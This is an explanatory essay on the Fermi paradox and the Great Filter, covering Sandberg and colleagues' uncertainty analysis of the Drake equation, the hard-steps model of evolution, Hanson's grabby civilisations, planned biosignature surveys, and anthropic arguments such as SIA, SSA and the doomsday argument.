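Sandberg and colleagues think the empty sky surprises people because a mistake about averages leads them to expect too many civilizations when they use the Drake equation.

Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) illustrates the mistake with a coin flip. If God flipped a fair coin and made 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average number would be 5 billion. Someone who knew only that average would be baffled by an empty sky, even though it would only mean that the coin had landed tails.

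Sandberg and colleagues give a more realistic toy example. Nine factors multiply together to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a star, and we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2. People usually plug in the middle value, 0.1, for all nine. That makes the chance one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. The probability that it contains none is then 3.7 × 10^−44.

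If one instead draws each factor at random from its range many times, the galaxy is empty in 21.45 per cent of the draws. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but only because a minority of draws produce very crowded galaxies. In half the draws the expected number is below about nine, and a few small factors are enough to push it below one. Accounting for uncertainty therefore makes an empty galaxy an ordinary outcome instead of a nearly impossible one, without assuming a hidden catastrophe or being pessimistic about any factor.

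Sandberg and colleagues then applied the same method to published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. These dozens of estimates range from 3 × 10^−4 to 10^8, and 64 per cent of them exceed 100. The team broke the estimates into their factors, randomly drew a value for each factor from those proposed by different researchers, and multiplied the draws together. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median 100. But about 30 per cent of the combinations gave an expected number below one for the galaxy, and 10 per cent gave a number so low that we would be alone in the observable universe.

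Recombining published guesses doesn't turn them into data, and Sandberg and colleagues don't claim that it does. In a popular summary of the paper, they describe the exercise as a measure of what people who have studied the question consider reasonable. They expect the published values to lean towards optimism, since sceptics write fewer papers about aliens. Even if these values are only opinions, they imply that an empty galaxy should not astonish anyone.

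Their preferred model uses their own judgement of the science, and most of its uncertainty concerns the origin of life. They treat this as a chemical event that happens at some rate in each unit of suitable material. The time available might be ten million years or ten billion. The volume might be whole oceans or thin films of warm, concentrated chemicals, a difference of 20 or more powers of ten. The rate itself might vary by more than 100 powers of ten, because the time needed to form the right sequence by chance grows exponentially with the sequence's length. They centre the estimate on one origin of life per planet, which is generous, and give it a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten.

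The mean number of civilisations in the galaxy is now 27 million and the median is 0.32. Without evidence from the sky, this model gives a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Failed searches of nearby stars raise the chance that we are alone in the galaxy by only a few percentage points. The absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy raises it to 99.6 per cent, and the chance for the observable universe to 85 per cent.

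### What the silence does to L

Sandberg and colleagues also worked out how much an empty sky should lower our estimate of each factor in the Drake equation. Depending on the kind of evidence, the median estimate for the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median for L, the lifetime of a detectable civilisation, falls by a factor of about 2 at most. They therefore call pessimism about human survival based on the Fermi paradox "unfounded".

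When evidence lowers the estimate of a product of several factors, most of the reduction falls on the factors with the widest uncertainty. Suppose a household's accounts are missing half a million pounds. If the grocery bill might be wrong by ten pounds and the value of the house by a million, the error is almost certainly in the value of the house. In this model, the origin of life can vary by far more than 100 powers of ten and L by only eight, from 100 years to 10 billion, so an empty sky mostly lowers the estimate for the origin of life.

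This is a good argument, but its conclusion comes largely from the widths of the priors. Only L and the fraction of civilisations that become detectable describe our future, and the model lets that fraction vary only between 0.01 and 1. If life arose on every suitable planet, the model's worst values for everything else would still leave one civilisation for every hundred thousand galaxies. The model therefore assigns zero probability to a late filter strong enough to empty the observable universe, whatever astronomers see. L also cancels out of the settlement calculation, which produces the largest changes. That calculation depends only on the rate at which new civilisations appear, so the silence could not have lowered the estimate of L.

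Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion could change if the fraction of civilisations that become detectable turned out to be radically uncertain, or if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past factors to less than seven orders of magnitude. They use a narrow prior for the late factors because they regard any mechanism reliable enough to be a late filter as highly speculative. Someone who finds one of those mechanisms plausible on other grounds should use a wider prior, and will get a different answer.

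### Objections to the priors

In *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved* (2020), Fodor argues that Sandberg and colleagues' method is biased towards an empty universe because it multiplies many small numbers, most of which can't exceed one. He also objects that their main result depends on one factor, the origin of life, which they model in an unusual way without clear justification. When he re-estimated the models with choices he finds more plausible, the paradox returned.

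A commenter replied that there is nothing strange about multiplying probabilities, which seems right, since the Drake equation is itself a product. Sandberg and colleagues agree that the origin of life alone can drive the result. Even with every other factor at the most optimistic value in the literature, their uncertainty about life's origin leaves a 32 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The important question left from Fodor's complaint is whether a range of a hundred or more powers of ten reflects honest ignorance or exaggerates it.

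A well-known argument for a much narrower range starts from the fact that life appeared early in Earth's history, which would be a lucky accident if its origin were very improbable. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) reports that Lineweaver and Davis used this argument to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that life starts on more than 13 per cent of Earth-like planets. If they are right, the origin of life could account for hardly any of the filter. The paper objects that they began with a uniform prior, which puts most of its weight on moderate values and ignores extreme ones. It also mentions an earlier criticism that intelligent observers take a long time to evolve, so they would never find that life on their planet had begun recently.

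The paper recommends a prior associated with the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, which puts most of its weight near 0 and near 1. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) explains the intuition, following a paper by Kipping and Lewis. If an unknown compound is dropped into many identical beakers of water, it will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in hardly any. Dissolving in half would be a suspicious coincidence. Likewise, life may arise on nearly all similar planets or on hardly any. This supports Sandberg and colleagues against Fodor, because it makes "almost never" a serious possibility from the start. But the same intuition could apply to civilisations, which may nearly always expand or hardly ever do so. Anyone who accepts extreme values for the past but not for the future needs to explain why.

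Correlation is a further worry. Sandberg and colleagues report that it makes little difference in two cases they modelled, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts sterilising whole regions. Verendel and Häggström had a somewhat different source of correlation in mind, our ignorance about whether this universe favours complexity at all levels. That ignorance would link the factors in our estimates even if every planet were physically isolated.

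In *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012), the probability theorist David Aldous calls the Great Filter "a highly speculative theory". He says its implicit claim is that a probability model can test whether the history of life on Earth fits the hypothesis that intelligence was very unlikely. He sets out some of the many objections to the theory, but gives a mathematical argument that one of them has no force. That objection is that the theory follows a single line of steps to intelligence, when evolution could have taken many branching routes.

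Hanson had informally answered a related worry. If there were other routes to a visible civilisation, more planets should have succeeded, so each route must be even harder than we thought. Aldous's criticism applies most directly to attempts to infer the filter's position from the timing of events on Earth. The calculation with 40, 10 and 50 per cent doesn't use that history, but it is no less speculative, because someone had to choose the 40 and 10 per cent figures.

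### How large an update is justified

Overcoming Bias' *Beware Future Filters* states the alarming inference that either the entire filter is in our past or some future danger is "far worse than it seems". This dichotomy is nearly right, but it gives no reason to think the two possibilities are equally likely.

An empty sky can multiply the probability of a late filter by at most one divided by the prior probability that the sky would look empty. Suppose someone accepts the 32 per cent chance that the origin of life is rare enough by itself to leave us alone in the observable universe. Their prior probability of an empty sky is then at least 32 per cent, so seeing one can at most roughly triple their probability of a late filter. If they started with 5 per cent on a late filter and the remaining 63 per cent on a crowded universe, the empty sky rules out the crowded universe and raises the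 probability of a late filter to 5/37, or about 14 per cent.

The effect on survival is smaller still. Suppose that a late filter means certain extinction, which exaggerates the danger, and that humanity otherwise faces a 10 per cent risk. The total risk is then 14.5 per cent before accounting for the silence and about 22 per cent after. That increase would matter if the 5 per cent were well founded, but the resulting risk is still much lower than the near-certain doom that people sometimes infer from an empty sky.

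Starting points outside this range give very different answers. A biologist who was 90 per cent sure that the past steps are hard enough to empty the universe, and gave 5 per cent to a late filter, would raise the chance of a late filter to barely above 5 per cent. Someone who gave only 1 per cent to hard past steps and the same 5 per cent to a late filter would raise it to 83 per cent. Hanson's warning applies to this second person, who believes the plausible stories about easy evolution and expects successful civilisations to be visible. Sandberg and colleagues would reply that nobody knows enough chemistry to justify the 1 per cent. On present evidence their argument is stronger, so the silence alone should make most people only modestly more concerned, and very few drastically so.

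If we come to fear a late filter more, we should raise our estimates of some dangers more than others. *The Great Filter isn't magic either* describes two hypothetical studies of nuclear war, a risk previously put at 10 per cent. One finds that earlier work missed many key facts and lowers the estimate to 5 per cent. The other uses excellent data and raises it to 20 per cent. The first study makes nuclear war a better candidate for the filter, even though its estimate is lower. A filter has to destroy nearly every civilisation, so the true risk would have to be close to 100 per cent, and the first study leaves more room for that because it shows how little we know. By this reasoning, the empty sky should hardly change our view of asteroids, whose risk astronomers can estimate well, and should add more to our fear of engineered diseases, whose risk nobody can estimate well.

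Evidence about the danger itself can quickly outweigh all of this. According to the same post, 20 bits of information can overcome prior odds of a million to one. Twenty independent observations would provide that much if each were twice as likely when the danger is survivable as when it is a filter.

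## What biology and astronomy can say about where the filter lies

How much an empty sky should worry someone depends on how hard they think the past steps in the history of life were. Rocks preserve rough dates for these steps, and the next generation of space telescopes may be able to check other planets for life. The telescopes are more promising, because we can learn surprisingly little from the dates about how hard each step was.

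### Five locks in one hour

The physicist Brandon Carter started this line of thought in 1983, as Mills and colleagues recount, when he noticed that humans appeared about 5 billion years after Earth formed, a time similar to the roughly 10 billion years that the Sun will shine steadily. The speed of evolution has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so the time evolution typically needs to produce observers is probably either much shorter or much longer than 10 billion years. If it were much shorter, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that it is much longer. Most planets would then run out of time, and the few that produce observers would tend to do so late.

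Hanson uses locks to show what a lucky planet's history would look like. Suppose you have one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error. The first has one dial with ten numbers, the second has two dials, and so on up to five. You will nearly always fail, because the last lock alone takes 100 hours on average. But in the rare cases when you open all five in time, the averages look quite different:

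| Dials | Usual average time | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

On average, another 14 minutes are left over at the end. The two hardest locks take equally long, although one is ten times harder than the other, because an hour is so short compared with 10 or 100 hours that you are about equally likely to find the right combination in any minute. Adding a dial makes success ten times rarer but doesn't change when in the hour it tends to happen.

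*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule. If a planet completes n hard steps in the available time T, each hard step takes T/(n + 1) on average, and the time left over averages the same. Easy steps use up only a little of T. The chance of completing all the hard steps is proportional to T^n, so with six hard steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely.

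Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, and each would take far longer than a lifetime to appear in any particular cell. But a person has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40 per cent of people develop cancer. The ages at which they develop it fit the power law that the model predicts. The model therefore works where its assumptions hold, but it is disputed whether they hold for the history of life.

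### Counting the steps

If they do hold, the gaps between events indicate how many hard steps there were. Hanson and colleagues give Earth about 5.4 billion years to complete them, of which about 1.1 billion remain. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear once Earth was habitable. With n hard steps, the expected gap is 5.4/(n + 1) billion years, so a gap of 1.1 billion years implies about four steps and a gap of 0.4 billion implies about twelve. Hanson and colleagues settle on six, with anything from three to twelve plausible. Carter had proposed only one or two, because he thought Earth would stay habitable for another 5 billion years. Later models cut that to between one and two billion, and less remaining time implies more steps.

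Mills and colleagues doubt the model but grant that the record seems to fit it. They consider the five candidates most often proposed: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between these average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest.

This is weaker support than it looks. Hard steps take equally long only on average, so the gaps in any single history should vary a lot. In the lock example, the standard deviation of the gaps is at least 76 per cent of the mean. For the five candidate steps, it is 0.2 to 0.4 billion years, or between a quarter and a half of the mean. If anything, the record is more regular than hard steps would usually produce, but five dates are too few to be sure, and a different list of steps would give different gaps.

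Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler and Bonsall also argued from these dates in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021). They left animals off the list because multicellular life evolved many times. But any argument from timing to rarity has the problem the locks illustrate. A step that took hundreds of millions of years probably isn't one that usually happens quickly, but the dates put no upper limit on how improbable it was. If a planet completes nine steps, we would expect the same dates whether each step takes 30 billion years on average or 30 trillion, yet a planet is 10^27 times less likely to complete them in the second case. So we can't use the number of steps to judge whether the past steps are improbable enough to explain the silence. That requires evidence from chemistry and biology, or a prior.

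### Whether any step was hard

Carter found it hard to think of a reason why evolution would have been greatly delayed if all the steps were easy. Mills and colleagues reply that geology provides one, because Earth could not have supported humans any earlier. Complex cells, animals and humans all need oxygen, and Earth's air contained almost none until about 2.2 billion years ago, when 52 per cent of the planet's history had passed. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, 91 per cent of the way through. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent.

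If the period in which humans could live on Earth began 0.4 billion years ago and will end 1.1 billion years from now, it lasts 1.5 billion years. Because 1.1 billion of those years remain, the formula for hard steps implies fewer than one hard step since the period began. Earlier steps may still have been hard, but our late arrival would no longer be evidence that they were.

The other main reason for calling these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for this. The first lineage to take a step may have prevented others from following, either by taking the available food and space or by changing the planet. Life itself may be an example, since it filled the air with oxygen and so destroyed the conditions in which it began. Or the step may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out without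 a trace.

An evolutionary step that seems to have happened only once may have happened at other times and left no trace. Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once captured a free-living photosynthetic bacterium and turned it into a working part, in the ancestors of algae and plants. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did it separately, about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived a billion years ago and then died out, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

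These are good reasons not to treat a unique event as an improbable one, but they don't show that the steps were easy. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't falsified the hard-steps model. By some estimates, there was enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before any animal fossils, so a lack of oxygen may not have delayed the evolution of animals. Their account also requires that planets like Earth tend to accumulate oxygen. They argue that oxygen was bound to build up eventually once photosynthesis had evolved, but they concede that if the buildup was a lucky accident, it would be a hard step in geology instead of biology.

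Hanson anticipated part of this criticism in 1998. He noted that complex cells appear in the fossil record at about the time oxygen appeared, and suggested that the hard step might have happened earlier, in populations too small to leave fossils. The later paper adds that a fixed delay leaves less time for the hard steps. Both points are sound, but they show only that hard steps are compatible with a slow build-up of oxygen. The dates are evidence for hard steps only if they are difficult to explain without them, and theslow build-up of oxygen can also explain them.

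Mills and colleagues overstate their case when they say that the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps model, because hard steps are only one possible source of the improbability. Even if intelligent life evolved easily, the filter could still lie in our past, because very few planets may start with the right mass, composition and orbit.

The woman in the earlier example began with 40 per cent on an early filter, 10 per cent on a late one and 50 per cent on none. Suppose this criticism persuades her, before she looks at the sky, to move half of the 40 points to "no filter". An empty sky then leaves 20 points for an early filter and 10 for a late one, so her probability of a late filter is one in three instead of one in five. The discovery of independent life on Mars would have raised it by the same amount.

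### Expanding civilisations we cannot see yet

Hanson and colleagues describe a universe in which many civilisations expand visibly and the sky still looks empty to us, whereas the discussion so far has taken the silence to mean that hardly any do. They call these civilisations "grabby" if they spread at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy, prevent others like us from arising there, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them.

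They introduce such civilisations to explain why we appeared so early. About 95 per cent of stars will outlive the Sun, and some will last about two thousand times as long. If a civilisation requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce one, so most civilisations should arise in the distant future around small, long-lived stars. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1 per cent of civilisations would have appeared by now. Even if no planet stays habitable for longer than 10 billion years, we would be among the earliest 11 per cent.

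Grabby civilisations would explain why we arrived early. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise in empty space, so any civilisation that finds itself in empty space must have arisen before then.

The model has three parameters, and each comes from something we can observe:

- The number of hard steps determines how steeply the rate of new grabby civilisations rises with time. Hanson and colleagues take this from Earth's history.
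- Our own date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, sets the timescale. They assume that if we were to become grabby we would do so soon, and that our date is a typical one for a grabby civilisation to begin.
- The empty sky indicates how fast these civilisations expand.

The last inference works because of a selection effect. If a civilisation spreads slowly, its light reaches distant observers long before its ships do, so many observers would see it coming, but if it spreads at nearly the speed of light, the ships arrive soon after the light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the share of visible civilisations that would already have reached us is the cube of their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. That share is 73 per cent at nine tenths of light speed and 0.1 per cent at one tenth. We could not have evolved anywhere they had already reached, so an empty sky would be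 very surprising if they spread slowly but not if they spread fast.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light and already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants also expanded, they would meet another such civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

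The model still has a filter, since a civilisation that arises once in a million galaxies is extremely rare. But under the model, an empty sky only limits how many civilisations started expanding early and near enough for us to see them. It is much weaker evidence of how many are expanding now.

The model also doesn't establish our own chances of becoming grabby, because it describes grabby civilisations directly and leaves open how many quiet ones there are for each. In a Twitter poll by a member of Hanson's team, the median estimate of humanity's chance of becoming grabby was equivalent to about 40 per cent. If that is typical, quiet civilisations are only about two and a half times as common as grabby ones, and we should expect to find none nearby. For even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy, there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet ones for every grabby one.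 For one to be active there now, the ratio would have to exceed ten million, assuming that each lasts a million years. Hanson and colleagues point out that hoping humanity has a good chance of becoming grabby therefore conflicts with hoping to detect signals from other civilisations.

The weakest part of the argument is its starting premise, that we are early. The estimate of six hard steps compares Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, while the claim that we are early compares us with civilisations on every kind of planet. If long-lived planets are habitable and there are many hard steps, nearly all civilisations should be on long-lived planets. Ours is not, which is evidence that these two conditions don't both hold. If they don't, we hardly look early.

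The deadline removes only part of this difficulty. Even if the deadline were tomorrow, a planet that has had 10 billion years would be about 120 times as likely to have completed six hard steps as Earth, which has had 4.5 billion. Frequent stellar explosions may have made the early universe too dangerous for complex life, which would weaken this objection. The strength of the objection also depends on which observers we should compare ourselves with, and different rules for reasoning from one's own existence give different answers. Until that is settled, the figure of 40 to 50 per cent is better read as a consequence of the model than as a measurement.

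The second assumption to question is that expansion would be visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts that civilisations which harvest the energy of whole galaxies are rare or absent, but argues that machines could spread while using much less energy. In that case an empty sky is weak evidence that nobody is expanding, and searching for old artefacts on the Moon might be more useful than looking for engineered galaxies. Hanson and colleagues also allow that grabby civilisations might alter their surroundings only subtly. If so, we can't infer their speed from the empty sky, and astronomers might one day find the edges of their territory as faint circular arcs.

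### What searches can exclude

Searches for large-scale engineering have already set some limits on how common it is. A civilisation that uses a star's light must release the energy as heat, which can be detected in the infrared. A 2015 survey of about 100,000 galaxies by Griffith and colleagues found none in which a civilisation was turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into waste heat. This is good evidence against the most extreme kind of expansion in those galaxies, but the survey would have missed a civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's starlight.

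There are no comparable limits yet for life on planets around other stars. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculated what limit LUVOIR, a proposed space telescope, could set. Its largest version could check about 60 rocky planets at the right distance from their stars for liquid water for biosignatures, which are signs of life such as oxygen and methane together in the atmosphere. If a fraction f of these planets had detectable life, the chance of finding none among 60 would be (1 − f)^60. That chance falls below 5 per cent when f is about one in twenty, so finding none would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than about 5 per cent of such planets have detectable life. A smaller telescope that could study only ten planets would give a limit of about 26 per cent.

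Technology would be harder to rule out. Its signs include industrial gases such as chlorofluorocarbons, which are easiest to detect at infrared wavelengths that LUVOIR would not cover. Suppose a second, infrared telescope searched the same 60 planets and found no technology. If only one in twenty of them, or three planets, had life, up to 64 per cent of inhabited planets could still have detectable technology. That limit would fall to 5 per cent if all 60 had life.

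A limit of 5 per cent accounts for little more than one of the filter's 22 powers of ten. Finding life would be far more informative, especially if astronomers could tell what stage it had reached. Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggest that if many planets had simple life but few had oxygen-rich atmospheres, the filter would lie between those two stages. If many planets had oxygen-rich atmospheres but no technology, it would lie close to our own stage, just before or just after it. Mills and colleagues would also expect many oxygen-rich planets, but they predict signs of technology on the older ones.

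Haqq-Misra and colleagues would celebrate the discovery of many planets with advanced technology, because it would show that civilisations can survive the dangers of heavy energy use. Hanson would call the same discovery bad news, since all those civilisations would have failed to spread. Both can be right, because the discovery would make survival look more likely and expansion less likely. Someone who mainly fears extinction should give more weight to what it implies about survival.

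### How far each discovery would move the estimate

After seeing an empty sky, the woman in the original example had 40 points on the origin of life, 40 on later past steps and 20 on a late filter. Suppose a survey of 60 suitable planets finds no sign of life. She would expect this if the origin of life is the filter. If life starts easily, how likely this result is depends on how often such life would be detectable. The table gives her new probability of a late filter after that survey and after some other discoveries.

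| Discovery | Probability of a late filter |
|---|---|
| No life on 60 planets, if easy life would show on one in 100 | 15 per cent |
| No life on 60 planets, if easy life would show on one in 20 | 2 per cent |
| A possible sign of life on Mars, with a one in five chance of being real and independent of life on Earth | 23 per cent |
| Many planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life | 50 per cent |
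| Another technological civilisation that arose independently in our galaxy | close to 100 per cent |

The fourth row assumes that she divided her points for later past steps equally between those before and those after the rise of oxygen. The figure in the last row is so high because a second civilisation so close to us would mean the path to our stage is easy. A late filter would not necessarily mean extinction.

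The third row is the closest to a discovery that people have already claimed. In 2025 scientists reported a potential biosignature in a Martian rock, meaning a feature that living things might have made but that chemistry without life might also explain. Hanson wrote his essay after a similar report, in 1996, of possible traces of life in a Martian meteorite. Such a claim should move her estimate only in proportion to the chance that the traces come from life and that this life began separately from ours. If that chance is one in five, her probability of a late filter rises by less than three percentage points.

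## Reasoning from our own existence as observers

The woman in the earlier examples thought an early filter four times as likely as a late one, and news from other planets could change her mind. Some philosophers think she has overlooked her own existence as evidence. A late filter leaves many people in her position, whereas an early one leaves very few, because nearly every planet fails before it produces anyone who can wonder about filters. Whether this should make her lean towards a late filter depends on how one may reason from being an observer at all, which philosophers dispute.

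### One coin and eleven possible people

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one person, in room 1. If it lands tails, the machine creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. You wake up in one of the rooms knowing all this, but you don't know your room number. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in a chosen reference class, here the people in the rooms. Somebody was going to wake up whichever way the coin fell, so waking up is no evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 50 per cent. You then see from the door that you are in room 1. This was certain if the coin landed heads but had only a one in ten chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads rises to 10/11, or 91 per cent.

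The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that your own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) describes this as reasoning as if you were selected from all possible observers, not just the actual ones. Ten people would wake up after tails and only one after heads, so under SIA you should give heads a probability of 1/11, or 9 per cent, before you see the number on your door. Finding yourself in room 1 multiplies the odds on heads by ten, which brings the probability back to 50 per cent.

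Both rules have odd consequences. Under SSA, it makes no difference if the machine fills room 1 before tossing the coin. Someone who knows they are in room 1 should then be 91 per cent sure that a fair, untossed coin will land heads. SIA avoids this but faces the presumptuous philosopher problem, which Lacki (2021) discusses in *The Noonday Argument*. A philosopher who accepts SIA would conclude, without making a single observation, that the universe is enormous, perhaps with odds of 10^100 to one. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* examines several arguments for SIA and finds them flawed or inconclusive.

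SSA also needs a reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Lacki notes that it could be as wide as all sentient beings or as narrow as people exactly identical to you now. He argues that the widest class leads to absurdity. If a theory includes many observers unlike you, a random observer is less likely to be you, so SSA counts against all such theories and ends up favouring the one in which you are the only observer.

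### The doomsday argument

Brandon Carter, the physicist behind the hard-steps model, also helped originate a notorious argument about human extinction, which the philosopher John Leslie and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott developed. It has the same structure as the coin toss, with birth order in place of room numbers. About 109 billion people have been born so far. Suppose you think the total number of people in all of history is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, your chance of having your exact place in the birth order is one in 200 billion if history is short and one in 200 trillion if it is long. The short history therefore becomes a thousand times as likely as the long one, even though you have learned nothing about wars, diseases or asteroids.

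Gott's version is simpler than Leslie's. If we are at a random point in history, there is a 95 per cent chance that we are in the middle 95 per cent of it, which would put the number of people still to be born between about 3 billion and 4 trillion. Lacki parodies this with a teacher who reasons that, since Copernicus showed we are not at the centre of things, we are probably not in the middle of history either. The teacher is 95 per cent confident that the number still to be born is not between roughly 100 and 120 billion, so it could be many trillions or zero. The parody works against Gott because his interval is only one of many he could have chosen. It doesn't affect Leslie's version, which depends on the likelihood of your birth rank rather than on a choice of interval.

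SIA exactly cancels Leslie's version, just as it brought the coin back to 50 per cent. The long history contains a thousand times as many people, so your existence makes it a thousand times as likely, and your birth rank then removes that factor. Lacki finds this hard to believe, because nobody starts out thinking that a future in which our descendants fill the galaxy is 10^20 times as likely as extinction in 2100, then returns to even odds on learning that the year is 2021.

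### Why the same rule puts the filter ahead

Many people who disliked the doomsday argument adopted the self-indication assumption (SIA) to escape it. *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace, 2010) showed that SIA has a pessimistic implication too, because it makes it more likely that the Great Filter is still ahead of us.

Katja Grace's argument is easiest to follow with three imaginary worlds of three planets each. A planet can pass through three stages: simple life, a civilisation like ours, and a civilisation that colonises space. In every world one planet gets all the way and the filter stops the other two, but it stops them at different points:

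- If the filter comes before any life, only one planet is ever inhabited, and it passes through all three stages. That makes three inhabited stages.
- If the filter comes between simple life and intelligence, all three planets have simple life and one goes on to the later stages. That makes five.
- If the filter comes between our stage and colonisation, all three planets have simple life and a civilisation like ours, and one goes on to colonise. That makes seven.

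Suppose the three worlds start out equally likely. SIA weights them by the number of places you could be in each, which gives 3:5:7. You then account for being at the middle stage. Middle stages make up one of the three inhabited stages in the early-filter world, one of the five in the second world, and three of the seven in the third, so the weights become 1:1:3. The probability that the filter lies ahead has risen from one third to three fifths.

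With realistic numbers the shift is enormous. If a late filter would let a million times as many planets reach our stage as an early one, the woman's odds of 80 to 20 in favour of an early filter become 80 to 20 million, and she should be more than 99.999 per cent sure that the filter is late. The great uncertainty about life's origin that Sandberg and colleagues describe does not change this result, because SIA removes nearly all the weight from worlds in which life hardly ever starts.

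SIA removes the doomsday argument but supports Grace's because the two arguments compare different things. The doomsday argument compares a short human history with a long one, and each contains one person with your birth rank, so SIA favours neither. Grace compares universes with different numbers of civilisations at our stage, and SIA favours those with more. Since the sky appears empty, nearly all of those civilisations must fail later. *sia and the two dimensional doomsday argument* adds that SIA reinforces SSA here instead of cancelling it. SSA already favours worlds where people at our stage outnumber those at later stages, and these can also be the worlds with more people at our stage, which SIA favours.

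Hanson accepted the result. He writes in *Very Bad News* that he had adopted self-indication in the 1990s to block the doomsday argument, and that Grace's diagram made him "drastically increase" his estimate of existential risk. He also became more eager to improve refuges.

### The same worlds under other rules

Grace also tested SSA and full non-indexical conditioning, a rule associated with the statistician Radford Neal. Under Neal's rule, the weight of a possible world is proportional to the chance that anyone in it has exactly your experiences. This chance grows with the number of people broadly like you, so the rule usually agrees with SIA. Under SSA the result depends on the reference class, as *anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, her own summary of the thesis, explains. Here is what the rules imply for the three worlds if every inhabited stage has the same number of observers:

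| Rule | Filter before life | Filter before intelligence | Filter ahead of us |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning from existence | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| SIA | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| SSA, only our stage in the class | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| SSA, our stage and the later one | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| SSA, all three stages | 35% | 21% | 45% |

The fourth row is a form of the doomsday argument. A filter ahead of us means fewer future people for each person at our stage, so a random member of the reference class is more likely to be at our stage. If colonising civilisations had far more people than ours, the last figure in that row would approach the 60 per cent that SIA gives. The third row is the exception, because everyone in its reference class is at our stage in all three worlds, so being at our stage is no evidence about which world we are in.

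Grace concludes that we should expect a larger filter ahead than we otherwise would, if we are confident that one of the main rules is correct. She writes in her abstract that SIA and Neal's rule reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, while SSA gives different results with some parameters. A reader of her summary adds that a larger filter ahead makes AI less of a concern relative to other dangers, since an AI that expanded through space would not be a filter.

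### A version with expanding civilisations

In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, Olson and Ord (2021) replaced the three planets with a model of the whole universe. In the model, civilisations like ours appear at random at an unknown rate. A fraction q of them start to expand between galaxies at speed v and, like Hanson's grabby civilisations, prevent new ones from arising where they spread.

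SIA favours universes with many civilisations that, like us, find themselves in empty space 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. If civilisations appear at a higher rate, more of them are in this position, but only until expanding civilisations have filled most of space. The rate can be much higher before this happens if few civilisations expand or if they expand slowly. Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude for the rate as equally likely over a very wide range. Summing over all possible rates, they find that the prior probability of each value of q must be divided by q, and that of each speed v by v³. They then rescale the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

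Suppose q is the product of the chance of surviving until the technology exists and the chance of expanding after that. The same division applies to each factor, so a person cannot attribute all the pessimism to a harmless cause, such as civilisations that prefer not to expand. Someone who gives equal probability to a 90 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of survival starts with an average of 50 per cent. After the division, she should be 90 per cent confident in the lower figure, and her average chance of survival falls to 18 per cent.

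How far the estimate falls depends on how uncertain she was. If direct evidence had already narrowed the chance of survival to either 80 or 95 per cent, equally likely, SIA would raise her confidence in the lower figure only from 50 to 54 per cent. The change is much smaller than in Grace's example because that evidence has ruled out the very low chances of survival, which SIA weights most heavily. The result also applies only to independent risks that every civilisation at our stage faces, not to a danger peculiar to humanity.

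In this model, searching the sky more thoroughly wouldn't change the estimate of q, whether we found it empty or found some expanding civilisations. Only observing humanity's own successful start on expansion would restore the original estimate, and by then the estimate could no longer help us avoid the danger.

The factor of v³ makes Olson and Ord's argument testable. Someone who thinks the fastest practical spacecraft are equally likely to travel at a tenth or nine tenths of the speed of light should, under SIA, become about 99.9 per cent sure of the slower speed. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to the stars, aims for a fifth of light speed, and Olson and Ord predict that it will run into frustrating difficulties. If much faster travel proved practical, this would count against SIA or their cosmology, and so against their pessimism about survival.

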